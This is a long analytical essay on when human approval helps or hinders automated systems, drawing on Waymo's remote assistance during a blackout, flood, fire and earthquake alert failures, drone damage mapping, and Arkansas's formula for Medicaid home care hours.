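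Waymo has about 70 people on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, which the system passes to a free agent with the right certification. Agents don't watch particular cars. The requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

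In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that its staff answer a car's question in seconds on average and that the car can reject the answer. It added that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before anyone answers. By that description, the staff advise the car but don't make its decisions.

At some dark junctions during the blackout, a Waymo car that had asked for confirmation waited until it got an answer, so a human was in the loop for that crossing, whatever the company calls the job. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, had already asked what Waymo's cars do while they wait. The industry's scale of automation puts a car at level 4 if it can deal with its own difficulties, and at level 3 if it may need a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argued that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver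 would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Aurora's approach of pulling over is a better fallback where there is room, but there often isn't any in the middle of a crowded junction.

### How a queue forms

Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars if the cars need help at different times. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each car has a 1% chance of needing a person at any given moment, independently of the others. On average 30 cars need someone, with a standard deviation of

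√(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 5.4

so the number almost never gets near 70. A blackout breaks the assumption of independence, because it gives hundreds of cars the same problem together. If one in ten of the 829 cars in the dark area needs a person at the same moment, that makes 83, and the rest of the fleet adds about 22. There are now 105 cars for 70 people.

The waits can then become long quite quickly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each check takes two minutes, so 70 people clear 35 a minute, and that requests arrive at 45 a minute. The queue grows by

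45 − 35 = 10 cars a minute

and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins at that point will wait 300 ÷ 35, or nearly nine minutes. At 34 requests a minute the same staff would have kept up, apart from short waits when several requests happened to come together. A rise of about a third in demand is enough to turn a working service into one that blocks streets. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fell to 25 a minute, the 300 cars would need another half hour to clear.

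The request rate is unpublished, and the queue may have formed differently. A two-minute check is much longer than the seconds Waymo gives as normal. If a check took 20 seconds, 70 people could clear 210 requests a minute, and each of the 829 cars would have had to send a request about every four minutes to keep all 70 people busy. Waymo has not said what caused the queue, but requests may have come that fast, checks may have taken much longer than usual because a dark, crowded junction is hard to judge on a screen, or only some of the 70 may have had the right certification.

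Smith suggested that delays may also have grown because robotaxis were blocking one another, as pictures from that night showed. A car that received an answer might still have been unable to move until the car in front received one too. A system that treats each request separately can't account for this. Stalled cars may also cause new requests by getting in the way. If every 50 waiting cars in the invented example led to one extra request a minute, the queue after half an hour would be about 410 instead of 300.

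### Foreseen events at an unforeseen scale

Waymo's engineers had foreseen that traffic lights could fail and that a car might be unsure about crossing. The company introduced the confirmation check early on, when it had few cars, and says the check worked well in smaller outages. It had not prepared for hundreds of cars needing the check within the same few hours. The human confirmation meant to make each crossing safer became a bottleneck, and the waiting cars became a hazard. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, later said at a federal forum that the usual safety redundancy had been counterproductive that night.

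The blackout was an unanticipated exception for Waymo, which described it as a novel challenge. It was novel for a fleet of that size, but others had foreseen this kind of emergency. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads, and a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies in late 2024. The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

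Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's managers said they had delayed the suspension because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic and because Waymo wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

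Koopman's argument is the stronger one. Concern for passengers is a good reason not to cancel trips already under way, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept its service open for almost an hour after the requests surged. His distinction between management and software is a little too neat, though, since the cars waited in the road because engineers had designed them to wait.

The blackout required two kinds of human decision. Waymo's staff had to decide repeatedly whether a particular car should cross a particular junction, though the car could usually have managed the crossing alone. Somebody also had to decide, just once, whether the fleet should be on the streets at all, a judgment no individual car had the information to make. Waymo had people for both, but it built its safety procedure around the decisions about individual crossings.

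### Letting the cars go without an answer

Waymo's remedy is to have its cars send people fewer requests. Drutchas said the company had learned that it must be able to identify when and where the extra caution no longer makes sense, so that a car can proceed even if nobody has replied. Waymo also said it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now alerts its staff, according to the company.

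In the invented queue, Waymo would need 90 people on duty instead of 70 to keep up with 45 two-minute checks a minute, and they would have little to do on an ordinary day. Removing 10 of the 45 requests each minute would instead stop the queue from growing with no extra staff. A decision about a whole area can remove far more requests.

Letting a car cross without an agent's confirmation removes a safety check, and outsiders can't tell how useful that check was. It would help to know how often agents stopped a car that would otherwise have crossed. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused even to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo says that its 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is encouraging, but an agent had confirmed some of them.

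People can also make a crossing less safe. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car was supposed to be able to reject bad advice, but it followed this advice. One case can't show how often that happens, but nobody should count a human confirmation as an independent safeguard without checking how accurate the answers are.

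The remedy also fits blackouts better than other disasters. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads. Besides dark signals, there might be rubble in the street, gas leaks and people trying to leave. If the wireless networks failed too, the cars couldn't reach a remote agent however many Waymo employed. Some cars might do better to carry on, while others should get off an evacuation route. A default of proceeding when nobody answers would suit some of these situations and be dangerous in others.

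At the March hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It also would not commit to connecting its software directly to the city's warnings about areas to avoid. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, accepted responsibility for the communication failures.

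### When the person nearby has to drive

When remote help fails, people on the street often have to step in. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stuck robotaxi with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's intercom. If the company can't move the car, the firefighters may drive it away themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained at the hearing that this makes them "default roadside assistance".

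It had happened again the day before, in Austin, Texas. Early on 1 March, a Waymo picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, got in after about 30 seconds, and then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a garage. The episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. The ambulance had found another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

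More remote staff might not have helped, since there was only one car and no citywide queue, and the officer got through quickly. Waymo's agents can't drive a car remotely. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph, which might have cleared the road sooner. However, remote driving is more sensitive to connection delays and gives attackers a more valuable target.

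Koopman told Axios that people have an amazing ability to "muddle through a novel situation with high uncertainty", and that machine learning is at its worst in such situations. The Austin officer is a fair example of someone coping with an odd problem, although he also had a procedure to follow and access to the car. A remote agent watching through the car's cameras would have had neither his view of the street nor his freedom to act. His actions are therefore stronger evidence for having a capable person on the spot than for having one in a call centre.

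### What regulators did

In a letter of 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance. He accepted that the practice was not inherently unsafe and might be an important backup, but he objected to the secrecy around it and the lack of common standards. His office had found, for instance, that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local driving licences, while nearly all agents at the other companies hold American ones.

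On 8 July NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a clear pattern the agency had found over several months of these vehicles getting in the way of emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency. It told the developers to concentrate their resources on a solution and said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their proposals.

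The label affects what a company can reasonably offer as an excuse. A developer can argue that nobody should expect it to prepare for everything in the long tail, but that doesn't cover ambulances, which a city fleet meets constantly. Each emergency scene is different, but a developer knows in advance that its cars will have to keep out of the way. SFMTA had made the same point about disasters, saying they were certain to happen whether companies called them "long tail events" or "novel challenges".

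California has gone furthest in turning this into rules. A 2024 state law already required robotaxi companies to give emergency workers a phone line that a person answers within 30 seconds. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations in April 2026, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless vehicles electronically, and a company has two minutes from the message to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, and remote staff must meet new training and licensing standards. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

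The 30-second rule looks achievable. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours, or one every ten minutes, so a few people reserved for that line could probably have answered them all, unless many others were calling too. But answering quickly doesn't ensure that the car moves. The two-minute rule has a similar limit, because a car may still be stuck in traffic or waiting at a junction after the company tells it to leave.

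California police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. They must also give the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency workers should deal with the vehicles.

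California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after two incidents in two days. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get round highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on another freeway so that debris could be cleared. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block it with their patrol cars. The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and remains in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the problems. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) notes that the company had already faced restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

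Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states, but kept its service on ordinary streets. Its two recalls later that month covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had about 50% more vehicles than in February, when it had 70 remote staff on duty. It would need about 105 remote staff on duty to keep the same ratio of people to cars, and even that ratio was too low on the night of the blackout.

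## Flood alerts, false alarms and damage maps in disasters

During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis waiting for a person's confirmation got in the way of emergency crews. Officials who warn the public about floods and fires must also decide when to wait for a person's approval. Someone who has to approve each warning may stop a false alarm but will also delay the real ones. The delay matters little for a drone survey that is already a day old, but there is no time for approval when an earthquake's shaking will arrive in seconds.

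### The Kerr County flood

The Guadalupe River in central Texas floods often, but the flood that struck before dawn on 4 July 2025 was unusually large. It killed 117 people in Kerr County, 37 of them children, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The county's top official told reporters, "We didn't know this flood was coming" (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

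Warnings could reach phones by two main routes. Forecasters at the National Weather Service's regional office, which is staffed around the clock, can send a federal wireless alert to every phone in an area without asking the county. The lowest grade of flash flood warning doesn't trigger such an alert, so the office had decided in advance to give all its flash flood warnings a higher grade. The county's own system, CodeRED, sent calls and texts only to residents who had signed up, according to the San Antonio station KSAT (2025).

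The times below come from the federal review, the weather service's wording as CBS News printed it, and a hearing that state lawmakers held on 31 July 2025. Three outlets covered different parts of the hearing: KXXV (*Kerr County sheriff details timeline for early hours of July 4 floods*), The Texas Tribune (2025) and Texas Public Radio (*Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4*, 2025).

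| Time (a.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:14 | Weather service issues a flash flood warning for Kerr County | Hearing, KXXV |
| About 3:00 | River at Hunt begins its rise | Commerce Department Office of Inspector General |
| 4:03 | Weather service declares a flash flood emergency and names the Guadalupe at Hunt | CBS News |
| 4:22 | Volunteer firefighter asks dispatchers for a CodeRED alert | Hearing, The Texas Tribune |
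| 4:23 | Sergeant approves it | Hearing, The Texas Tribune |
| 5:01 | CodeRED alert goes out | Hearing, Texas Public Radio |
| 5:10 | River at Hunt peaks at 37.52 feet | Commerce Department Office of Inspector General |

The firefighter had seen a landmark sign under water on the highway and wanted people in Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. The dispatcher answered, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor." The hearing showed that the approval took one minute and the approved message then waited another 38, although early news coverage had put the delay at 90 minutes or more and the recording had made the approval rule look like the cause. Only two dispatchers were on duty, and they handled more than 600 calls in the first few hours, according to the reporter Ligon. They had to send the alert while also answering calls from people in the water, so the message sat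 in a queue, much like the questions from Waymo's cars.

With an alert at 4:23, CodeRED subscribers at Hunt would have had 47 minutes before the river peaked, instead of nine. Some would probably have used the time, but it is hard to say how many, because the river was already over the road and the weather service had declared an emergency 19 minutes before the firefighter called. People who had turned off federal alerts or had no signal would have missed the weather service's alert.

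The county needed its people to decide before the flood what river level would trigger an alert and who could send one without permission. KSAT (2025) reported that three county leaders told the lawmakers they had been asleep or out of town as the water rose, so a plan that depended on reaching them at 4 a.m. was a poor one.

A year later the county relied more on triggers. When the Guadalupe flooded again on 16 July 2026, officials began sending phone alerts at 1:36 a.m. They sent 59 in all and activated three new sirens as the water rose, according to Kerr County Lead. Water sensors set off six of a private company's sirens without any action by officials, waking people at a campground, and the county's dispatchers heard about it soon afterwards, according to Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026). The weather service still relied on information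 from people, basing its 3:00 a.m. emergency notice on what local emergency managers were seeing, according to the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026).

One person died in Kerr County in the 2026 flood. Comparing that flood with the one in 2025 makes the new system look better than it should, though, because the water "all came down at once" in 2025 and arrived in stages in 2026, according to a weather service hydrologist quoted in The Texas Tribune (2026).

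### The Los Angeles alert

On 9 January 2025, two days into the worst fires in the history of Los Angeles County, officials tried to warn people near a new one, the Kenneth Fire. The message was for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills, but it went to nearly 10 million people.

Los Angeles County (2025) explained in a letter to Congress how such a message normally travels. Fire commanders use a shared map to pick the zones in danger. A county representative at the command post passes the request to an alert team, whose operator selects the zones in software made by Genasys. The software sends the text and an outline of the area to IPAWS, a federal gateway that relays them to the mobile networks.

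A congressional inquiry, summarised in Office of Rep. Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), found that the operator selected the right zones at 3:56 p.m. but that the outline never reached IPAWS, which Genasys blamed on a network disruption. It also found that the software gave the operator no warning that the outline was missing, and that the alert went to the whole county. The county said that it knew of nothing unusual on the operator's screen and that nobody had been able to reproduce the error.

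The congressman's office called this a software failure, while Genasys blamed a loss of connectivity. The difference matters for liability but not much for design. Networks often fail in disasters, so a program that treats a missing area as "everyone" is faulty regardless of what cut the connection. The system had incorrect information about its own state, so a second official checking the same screen would have approved the message too. Genasys has since added a prompt that tells the operator when an alert is about to go county-wide, which gives the operator a chance to stop a mistaken one.

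People did better after the mistake, when the Los Angeles alert team cancelled the message in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later. In Ontario in 2020, a duty officer mistakenly sent an alert about a nuclear power plant, and the correction took 108 minutes, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro. Despite the Los Angeles correction, old alerts kept reaching some phones for days, which the inquiry attributed to overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and long alert durations. The first message was also vague about location, so people far from the fire couldn't easily tell that it wasn't for them.

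Two nights earlier, the same county had made the opposite error. The Eaton Fire began on the evening of 7 January, and residents of eastern Altadena got evacuation orders at 7:26 p.m. Those in the west got theirs at 3:25 a.m., and all 17 people then confirmed dead had been on the west side, GovTech reported. The alert office sent evacuation messages only when fire commanders told it to. A house west of Lake Avenue, the dividing line, was burning by 12:55 a.m., and at 2:18 a firefighter radioed that the fire seemed to be moving west. Commanders ordered the alert at about 3:00, and it went out 25 minutes later, according to a synopsis by Los Angeles County.

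High winds had grounded the aircraft that would normally have tracked the fire, and the main front didn't cross Lake Avenue until after 5 a.m. The commanders had to make a hard judgement with poor information and unclear rules. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county commissioned, found no single point of failure but did find contradictory policies on who could order an evacuation. Nobody had settled who held the residual authority described in the earlier discussion of contracts.

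Field staff recall suggesting before midnight that the whole line of foothills needed evacuation orders, but their commanders don't recall the suggestion. Text messages found later mention only two zones, both already under orders, according to the McChrystal Group's amended *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026).

A standing rule could have helped, such as one that sends a warning to the surrounding zones when a house fire is confirmed, unless a commander objects. Emergency calls had reported fire west of Lake Avenue as early as 10:50 p.m., but the later damage survey listed no building at any of those locations. A rule that acted on unconfirmed calls would have sent the alert hours sooner, but it would have relied on reports that may have been wrong.

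### When approval is worth the wait

Approval pays when the harm of the false alarms it stops exceeds the harm of the delay it adds:

false alarms stopped × harm of each > real alerts × minutes of delay × harm per minute

As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 draft alerts are mistaken and that a human approver catches 8 of those 10. Suppose also that delaying one real alert by one minute does one unit of harm, and that a false alarm does 20. Approval then prevents 8 × 20 = 160 units of harm, but each minute it takes adds 90 units by delaying the 90 real alerts. Approval is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 1.8 minutes.

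On these figures, the benefit of a one-minute approval like the sergeant's outweighs the harm from the delay. For the full 39 minutes between the firefighter's request and the CodeRED alert, the harm would be 90 × 39 = 3,510 units, about 22 times the benefit. An office that keeps the approval step therefore has to count all the time until the alert goes out, including any wait for a free staff member. Genasys says its software cut the average time from request to alert in Los Angeles from 40–60 minutes to 6, but the decisive alert for western Altadena took 25.

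The number of false alarms that approval stops matters just as much. In the Kenneth Fire alert, the operator had no way to see the error, so approval could not stop that type of mistake and any delay did harm without any benefit. Quick corrections also weaken the case for approval. If a prompt retraction halves the harm of a false alarm, the break-even time in the example falls to about 53 seconds.

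The harm of a false alarm is the hardest figure to estimate, because much of it comes later, when people ignore a real warning. The Texas Tribune raised this as a possible factor in Kerr County, where residents often receive flood watches. The weather office's decision to send every flash flood warning to phones had this drawback, though it was probably still right in an area so prone to flash floods. The formula also leaves out real alerts that an approver wrongly blocks, and it counts every minute of delay as equally harmful. A minute's delay does little harm the afternoon before a storm but a great deal once the river is over the road, so an official has time to review a flood watch but may not have time to review an evacuation order.

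### Earthquake warnings and the false ShakeAlert

Earthquakes leave almost no time for a warning. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves and slower, damaging ones. Seismometers near the source pick up the fast waves, and computers estimate the earthquake's location and size from the first few seconds of data. If they predict strong enough shaking somewhere, phones there receive an alert. The system can't predict an earthquake before it starts, but an alert can arrive before the damaging waves because radio signals travel far faster than waves through rock.

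Damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a city 100 kilometres away in

100 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 29 seconds

If detection, calculation and delivery take 10 seconds, people have 19 seconds to get under a table. An official who took 20 seconds to check the data would use up all of that time. Closer to the source, where the shaking is worst, there may be no warning time even without this review.

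ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for the American west coast, sends its alerts automatically. On 4 December 2025 it sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that, to his knowledge, the system had overestimated earthquakes before but had never sent an alert when there was no earthquake.

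Five members of California's congressional delegation demanded an explanation, according to *False Earthquake Alert* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). USGS gave a preliminary one in January in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The software had misclassified readings from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres, a fourth was broken, and a fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

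Each of these faults is ordinary, but together they caused an exception that the safeguards missed. Requiring several stations to agree is a good check as long as they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that any one station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a large false reading at a given moment. Five independent stations would all do so once in 1,000⁵, or a million billion, moments. If an equally rare communications fault affects three of them together, only three separate things have to go wrong, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000³, or one in a billion, which is a million times more likely. Engineers can reduce the risk by counting stations that share a link as one station.

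Earthquake alert systems might also take distance into account. Damaging waves from Carson City would take about 83 seconds to cover 180 miles, so the software could have waited a few seconds longer before alerting the Bay Area, and in that time other stations along the way would have registered nothing. The wait would have to be short and automatic, because a large earthquake can keep growing along its fault towards places that at first seemed far enough away to be safe.

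The people at USGS do their work before an alert, when they choose the thresholds and design the checks, and after it. On 4 December they removed the false earthquake from the agency's website within moments, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025). Such a false alarm frightens people and sends some of them under desks, but a quick retraction undoes much of the harm. Occasional mistakes are therefore acceptable for the sake of speed, unless they become so common that people stop taking cover.

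### Damage maps from drones

After a hurricane, emergency managers want to know which buildings are damaged and which roads are open. Drone teams at recent disasters have delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could examine. A team at Texas A&M University trained a model to make the initial damage assessment and used it in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes it as the first such system for drone images used in a federally declared disaster.

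Mapping software first stitches the photographs into one image. The model then takes building outlines from an existing map, examines the pixels inside each outline and gives the building a damage grade. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. In earlier tests on disasters it hadn't trained on, it scored 0.554 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights every damage grade equally, while random guessing scored 0.175. The model is accurate enough to help sort buildings, but not to determine which families get aid.

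*Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes problems in the field that the developers hadn't prepared for. At Dekle Beach, a coastal community that Helene hit, wireless service was so poor that the drone team shrank its images before sending them. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres of ground, far coarser than in the images used to train the model. The researchers judged the results invalid and withheld them. When they later obtained the full images, 82.6% of the damage labels changed (38 of 46 buildings). The headline total of 415 counts the buildings the model processed, including these 46, so it overstates how many assessments emergency managers could use.

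The building outlines also didn't line up with the images, so the model sometimes graded lawn or road instead of a roof. The researchers moved the Dekle Beach outlines by hand after the field teams had gone home, and 39.1% of the labels changed. This figure measures only how often the old and new labels disagreed. Nobody had checked either set against the buildings, but Manzini and colleagues later described the figure as a loss of performance.

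The researchers also had to change the format of their results. They had supplied digital map files, but during Debby the emergency centre had only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. For Helene, they added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

In Florida, people inspected all the model's results before emergency managers received any. This check was well worth the delay. The images took about a day to reach the researchers from the field, so even an hour of inspection would have added only about 4% to the wait. At Dekle Beach, the inspection also kept a mostly wrong map from reaching emergency managers. Manzini and colleagues call human oversight the only practical safeguard for now, because every disaster produces images unlike the training data. They also admit that it can't continue in this form, since the inspectors were the researchers themselves, who may not be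 available next time. Running the model beside the drone team would remove most of the day's delay, and an hour of inspection would then be the slowest step.

It also matters which roads the inspectors check. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model that the team used to label roads. Emergency workers accepted more errors if the map came early, when they knew little else. They promptly checked any road marked as damaged, to see whether their vehicles could pass, but largely ignored the many roads marked as clear. These checks catch false alarms but not damage the model has missed. The model was poor at detecting such damage in tests, where its labels for partly blocked or flooded roads overlapped with the correct ones by less than 1%. A crew with only an hour for checking would do well to spend part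 of it on roads marked clear, starting with the ones its ambulances are about to use.

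## Home care hours set by formula and robots in care homes

A mistake in home care repeats every week until somebody corrects it, so there is usually time for a person to notice, whereas a late flood warning does most of its damage in one night. Noticing helps only if that person can change the decision. In 2016 Arkansas took that power from the nurses who assessed disabled people at home and used a formula to set care hours instead. Around the same time, care homes in Japan were trying out robots for lifting, company and exercise, but staff there could put a machine away when it didn't suit.

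### How answers became hours

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed at home. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours of care, often as many as 56, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service. From 2016, an assessor still visited and asked questions, but software set the hours.

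The formula came from InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how it worked. The assessor typed in answers to a long questionnaire, and the software used about 60 of them, such as those about weight loss, fever and whether the person was on a ventilator. It scored those answers and followed a kind of flowchart to place the person in a category. Each category had a fixed number of hours, which the assessor could not change.

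InterRAI's formula set only the proportions of care, so one category might get two or three times as much as another. State officials chose the actual hours. Suppose three equally large groups receive care in the ratio 1:2:3. If the lowest group gets 15 hours a week, the others get 30 and 45, and the average is 30. If the lowest group gets 20, the average is 40. Both versions treat similar cases alike, and choosing between them is a decision about how much money to spend.

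Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiffened hands. A nurse had given her 56 hours of home care a week. An aide came at eight in the morning, at lunch and in the evening. After the evening visit, Dobbs lay where the aide had placed her until the next visit 11 hours later. In 2016 a new assessor asked the usual questions, typed in the answers and told her that she would get 32 hours a week, a cut of 43%. Her condition hadn't improved. Neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand what had happened, and Dobbs began working out whether to give up church or a clean house.

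People who sued the state reported going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing the regular turning that prevents bedsores. They put the average cut at 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), though that figure covers only the people who sued.

### The case against the nurses

Arkansas said that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the new one was much more objective. Recipients answered that the state had produced no evidence of bias. The state's worry was still reasonable, because professionals who judge the same case often disagree by more than they realise. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price identical cases separately. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55%, while executives had expected about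 10%. A disabled person with an unusually strict nurse has a real grievance, but may never know that another nurse would have been more generous.

Inconsistent decisions by nurses are a good reason to use a formula, but they don't adequately explain a large average cut. If some nurses gave too many hours and others too few, a consistent rule with the same total budget would raise some people's hours and lower others'. Officials said a substantial share of people gained hours, but according to the recipients, the state couldn't produce figures for the changes in either direction.

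The formula also didn't remove all inconsistency, because people still had to score the answers. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who represented the claimants, said he had found the same people receiving wildly different scores when their condition hadn't changed. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who heads InterRAI, said studies suggest that this rarely happens. But for some people, a three instead of a four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

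If any assessor is equally likely to score someone on such a boundary three or four, and the two categories are 36 hours a month apart, two assessors will disagree half the time and their results will differ by 18 hours on average. Two nurses who set the hours directly, and typically differed by 10 hours, would be more consistent for that person. For someone well inside a category, the formula is much more consistent, because small differences in scoring don't change the hours. Fries accepted that there are always problem cases at the margin, and he had recommended letting people adjust the results somewhat and phasing in any cuts. By his account, Arkansas didn't follow this advice.

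### A correct answer and a missed need

One question on the form was about foot problems. De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, told Lecher that an assessor recorded none for one client because the client was an amputee. De Liban is the only source for this story, and it is unclear whether the answer changed the client's hours. Other questions covered how much help people needed with basic tasks, so the missing foot may well have been accounted for there.

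The example still shows how a form can fail. The answer is literally true, and nothing in it would have caused the software to flag it. The assessor followed the letter of the form but missed its purpose, the reverse of Aristotle's man with the ring, who broke the letter of a law but not its purpose. A nurse with discretion could have ignored the item and allowed time for getting the client in and out of bed. Under the new system, the person who could see the problem had no authority to add an hour. De Liban said the nurses told clients that the computer had made the decision.

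The software had two other faults. The vendor had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes, and Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19% of all beneficiaries. He said this was not an error, since New York used the same version, although his report called the other version a slightly better match for Arkansas. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, a mistake its president admitted. This produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and lowered hours for most of them.

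The diabetes problem emerged in court. De Liban asked Fries whether he could sort one person's assessment into a category himself. Fries worked through the answers of Ethel Jacobs, one of the claimants, and after a break the state's lawyer conceded that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state restored Jacobs's hours.

Officials could have run the same check before launch. If a fault affects 19% of files, the chance that 20 randomly chosen files all escape it is

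0.81²⁰ ≈ 0.015

so recalculating 20 cases by hand would have exposed it more than 98% of the time, provided the checker used the version that the state meant to buy. A fault that affects 3% of files would escape the same check more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). For rarer conditions it is better to pick a few files for each diagnosis. This sort of check needs somebody who understands the formula but no one at the bedside, and it catches coding faults far more reliably than a nurse who can only sense that a number looks low.

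Appeals didn't catch the faults. At one point before the federal court's ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedure. Neither the claimants nor the people hearing the appeals could see the calculation, so the success rate of under 5% didn't show that the original decisions were sound. The same problem had arisen in Idaho after a new formula cut some disabled people's funds by up to 42%. The state called its formula a trade secret, and according to a lawyer for the claimants, the people hearing appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

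### What the courts decided

Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, sued in federal court in 2016 and won better explanations. The state began listing which answers had changed since a person's last assessment, then went back to using the formula.

In a separate case in the state courts, a judge temporarily stopped the cuts. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017, finding that the claimants had suffered harm that money couldn't repair and that the state had probably given the public too little notice of the change. In May 2018 the judge barred the formula until the state adopted it properly, but the department kept using it under an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The legislature then told the department to drop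 the system, according to TechTonic Justice (2025), an advocacy group that De Liban founded.

These rulings concerned notice and explanation. No court held that the formula measured need badly, or that a nurse had to make the decision. The formula's replacement was technically simpler but in one respect harsher. It classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to the group's page *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. After another lawsuit, the state paid almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process. A simple rule can therefore do as much damage as a complicated one if it takes effect before people can contest it.

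### Insurers and the clinician's signature

Health insurers also use software to work out how much care to pay for after an illness. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict program estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. The program compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients.

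Insurers had a reason to want such a tool. Casey Ross, a reporter who investigated the tool, told Marketplace that there is real waste in these facilities. But an estimate based on similar patients describes a typical recovery, so whoever decides on coverage has to judge whether the patient's own recovery is typical.

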